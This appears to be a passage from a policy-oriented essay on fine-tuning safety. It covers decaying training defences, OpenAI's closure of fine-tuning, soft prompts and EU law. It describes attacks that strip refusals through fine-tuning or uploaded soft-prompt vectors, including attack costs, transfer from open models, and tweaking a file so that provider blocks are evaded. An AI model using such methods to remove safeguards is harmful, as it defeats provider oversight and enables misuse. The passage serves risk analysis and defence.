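Defences that act during training can weaken as training continues. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested several that mix safety examples into the customer's data. With the best of these, a Llama model trained on harmful examples complied with 4.6% of harmful requests after five passes through the data and 26.4% after twenty. Their own method estimates which direction of weight change would preserve refusals, then removes the part of each training step that opposes it. They report that it kept nearly all of the original safety in three open models with seven or eight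 billion weights, even with longer training.

All of these training defences require the provider to run the training. When training a soft prompt, it could limit the number of passes, add refusals to the data or filter the training steps, as it could for fine-tuning, but nobody has tested these methods on soft prompts. If the customer uploads a finished vector, the provider could still train it further on a few refusals, but without the customer's data it couldn't check whether the vector still worked for the customer's task.

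No single defence seems sufficient. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that a defence designed for one stage, such as before or during training, rarely stopped attacks at another. Recent work gives a provider several useful layers of protection, but little basis for promising that a fine-tuned model will keep refusing harmful requests.

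### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in three steps:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wrote that only the reasoning model o4-mini and versions of GPT-4.1 could still be fine-tuned. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and the smallest version of GPT-4.1 to shut down on 23 October 2026, and the other two versions of GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. If the user's list is right, a customer who fine-tunes a model at the last opportunity will be able to use it for about a week.

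OpenAI gave no reason in its timetable, but it did in an email to developers, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages don't mention misuse. Forum users guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money or free up computing power. This evidence doesn't show that OpenAI considered fine-tuning too dangerous to offer, so critics of soft prompts can't cite the withdrawal as a safety precedent.

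The stated reason is plausible. In experiments by Zhang, He and colleagues, fine-tuning raised Llama 2's score for writing database queries from 14.9 to 99.4, but GPT-4.1 started at 97.5 and rose only to 100. We can't tell from one task how often this happens, but when a model already does a task this well, neither fine-tuning nor a soft prompt can add much. If OpenAI is right about its customers, demand for soft prompts on its newest models is probably small too, except for tasks that are hard to put into words.

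### What other providers offer

Sawers wrote in May 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. He doesn't name the versions. In their 2025 tests, Murphy and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, on Bedrock, and versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.0.

Customers of open-weight models have more freedom. Sawers notes that OpenAI's decision doesn't affect LoRA adapters or QLoRA, a variant that needs less memory. A company can train an adapter on its own or rented computers and load it on any host that allows it. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned models with about eight billion weights in about 15 minutes per job on modern graphics cards.

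### Whether strong models should be open to customisation

FAR.AI's researchers want companies to weigh the danger before they open a model to fine-tuning. The organisation's *Illusory Safety* (2025) grants that fine-tuning has created new opportunities for specialised work, but says the safety of fine-tuning hasn't kept up with the models' abilities. Murphy and colleagues go further and advise companies to treat releasing any fine-tunable model as releasing its "evil twin", a copy with the same abilities and no restraints. Before release, they want the company to test how the model could help a criminal and to make a formal case that it couldn't cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

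This standard is hard to meet for the most capable models and easy for weak ones. It doesn't require anyone to stop offering fine-tuning altogether. It also spares the company the hardest technical problem, which is proving that its screening works.

The first argument for customisation is that it benefits customers. Sawers reports that in 2025 OpenAI was still advising businesses that a standard model was like a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned model was like a tailored one. A company can also fine-tune a small, cheap model to imitate a larger one on a narrow task. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* credits fine-tuning with GPT-4o's record score on a software-repair test and with progress in protein engineering.

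Outside research also depends on fine-tuning interfaces. Qi and colleagues, Murphy and colleagues, and the designers of the auditing agent all used OpenAI's interface. When it closes, independent researchers will find it harder to check whether a new OpenAI model still refuses harmful requests after further training, unless OpenAI gives them special access.

Ending fine-tuning could also harm competition. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss, of the software company Arize, who thinks customers have split into two groups. A few companies with their own machine-learning teams train models more than ever, while everyone else works on prompts and the software around the model. If providers stop selling fine-tuning, companies in the second group can't easily join the first. Soft prompts could give them a cheaper way to use their data, but only if the provider does the training, because a company without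 a machine-learning team is unlikely to run its own search for vectors.

These arguments conflict mainly over the strongest models. A company that wants to sort invoices or match a house style can often use a weaker model, and the case FAR.AI asks for is easy to make for such a model. Withholding access is a greater loss to customers and researchers who need the strongest models, but those models also have the greatest potential for harm.

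### The parity argument for vectors that the provider trains

Suppose a provider that offers fine-tuning on a model considers training soft prompts for it too. The provider would receive the same examples, could screen them the same way, and would control how long the training ran. It could test the result before the customer used it, keep the vectors on its own servers, and delete them if something went wrong. The customer would pay for each job and wait for it to finish. The soft prompt would probably also be less effective than fine-tuning at teaching the model new skills.

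Soft prompts look about as risky as fine-tuning, or less risky, on every point. A provider that accepts the risk of fine-tuning therefore has no clear safety reason to refuse to offer them, provided it tests the finished soft prompts as carefully as its fine-tuned models. It may still decline because few customers want them or because adapters work better.

The argument applies only to models that the provider allows customers to fine-tune. A provider that opened Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4.1 to fine-tuning accepted the risk of misuse for those models, but that does not show that it would accept the risk for newer, more capable ones. The argument will stop applying to OpenAI in January 2027, when its last fine-tuning customers stop training. Someone who accepts that the two services are equally risky, and is alarmed by the attacks on fine-tuning, could also conclude that the provider should offer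 neither.

### The parity argument for uploaded vectors

Vectors that customers upload are harder to compare with fine-tuning, and the answer differs from point to point.

Supporters of soft prompts have the advantage on how far a customer can change the model, because a soft prompt has to work through the existing weights. But this advantage is small for the misuse that worries providers most, since a soft prompt, like the ten fine-tuning examples of 2023, may only need to release abilities the model already has.

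The clearest difference is that the provider can read every fine-tuning example, even if it misses some attacks, but an uploaded vector comes with no data to review. The provider has to rely on testing the model's behaviour instead, and the auditor did much worse when it was limited to such tests.

An attempt with soft prompts also costs much less than one with fine-tuning. The jobs that Murphy and colleagues ran on commercial services cost $50 on average. At the illustrative prices of $1 and $5 per million input and output tokens, a request with 32 vectors, 500 tokens of text and a 300-token answer costs about $0.002, so $50 would pay for nearly 25,000 requests. But each request gives the customer much less than a fine-tuning job does, because it shows only how one candidate vector performed. The 2.5 million queries needed to imitate a gradient search one number at a time would cost about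 as much as 25 fine-tuning jobs, not counting the answers. An attacker who could use either service would probably still choose fine-tuning.

That choice supports the parity argument in one respect. If fine-tuning remains the easier way to attack a given model, also offering soft prompts adds little danger. This changes if the attacker can train the soft prompt on a closely related open model, because a single upload might then be enough.

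Detection is harder when customers can try new versions quickly. Murphy and colleagues' fine-tuning jobs took between one and a half and four hours, which leaves time for an audit after each one. A customer sending vectors could try thousands of versions in an hour. The provider could slow this down by requiring customers to register each soft prompt and wait for approval. That would prevent them from searching for a soft prompt on the hosted model, but customers of open-weight models could still train one elsewhere and register it once.

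The provider can disable a fine-tuned model at any time because the customer never has a copy, and the model also stops working when its base model does. A customer who uploads a vector, however, can keep the file. If the provider blocks that file, the customer can slightly change one number and upload a file that looks new but has the same effect. The provider can still make the file useless on its service by closing the customer's account, refusing all vectors, or retiring the model. But if the model's weights are public, the customer can use the file on another host.

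Allowing fine-tuning is therefore not enough to justify accepting uploaded vectors. The missing data and the speed of new attempts add risks, and the provider would need separate reasons to think it could manage them.

A provider could accept soft prompts without being able to read them if it had already made the case that Murphy and colleagues ask for, that its model can't cause severe harm even with every safeguard gone. A soft prompt that removed the safeguards then couldn't make the model cause such harm, unless it also added a dangerous ability. The provider would still have to deal with lesser harms, such as discrimination when a soft prompt is used to rank job applicants, and with faults in the software that loads the files.

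### Whether the law would treat a soft prompt as a modified model

Soft prompts are hard to classify under the distinction researchers draw between modifying a model and prompting it. Li, Liu and colleagues count prefix-tuning as fine-tuning because training adjusts parameters, but they exclude attacks that change the model's output through its input alone. The same vectors could therefore count as fine-tuning while a company trains them and as prompting when a customer sends them.

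In the European Union, the line can have legal consequences, because a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model may take on some of the duties of a model provider. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough threshold, the guidelines look at whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

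A soft prompt would fall far below that threshold. The computing power used in training grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens processed. Nordby trained soft prompts on about 15 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, so training a soft prompt for Llama 3 on the same amount of text as Nordby used would take around a millionth of the original computing power. Hardly any customer's fine-tuning would reach the threshold either. Under this test, it is therefore unlikely to matter whether a vector that changes no weights counts as a modification. However, a small change that removed a model's safeguards could greatly affect its risk even if it took little computing power.

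The provider of the original model keeps its own duties. EU law requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and an interface that let customers weaken the model's refusals would clearly belong in that assessment.

Stanford HAI's brief recommends that policymakers focus more on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risk than on whether a model is open or closed. It argues that a closed model with a fine-tuning interface carries much the same risk as an open one. The same approach would suit soft prompts, because a regulator could hold a company responsible for how it used a soft prompt without first deciding whether the company had modified the model.
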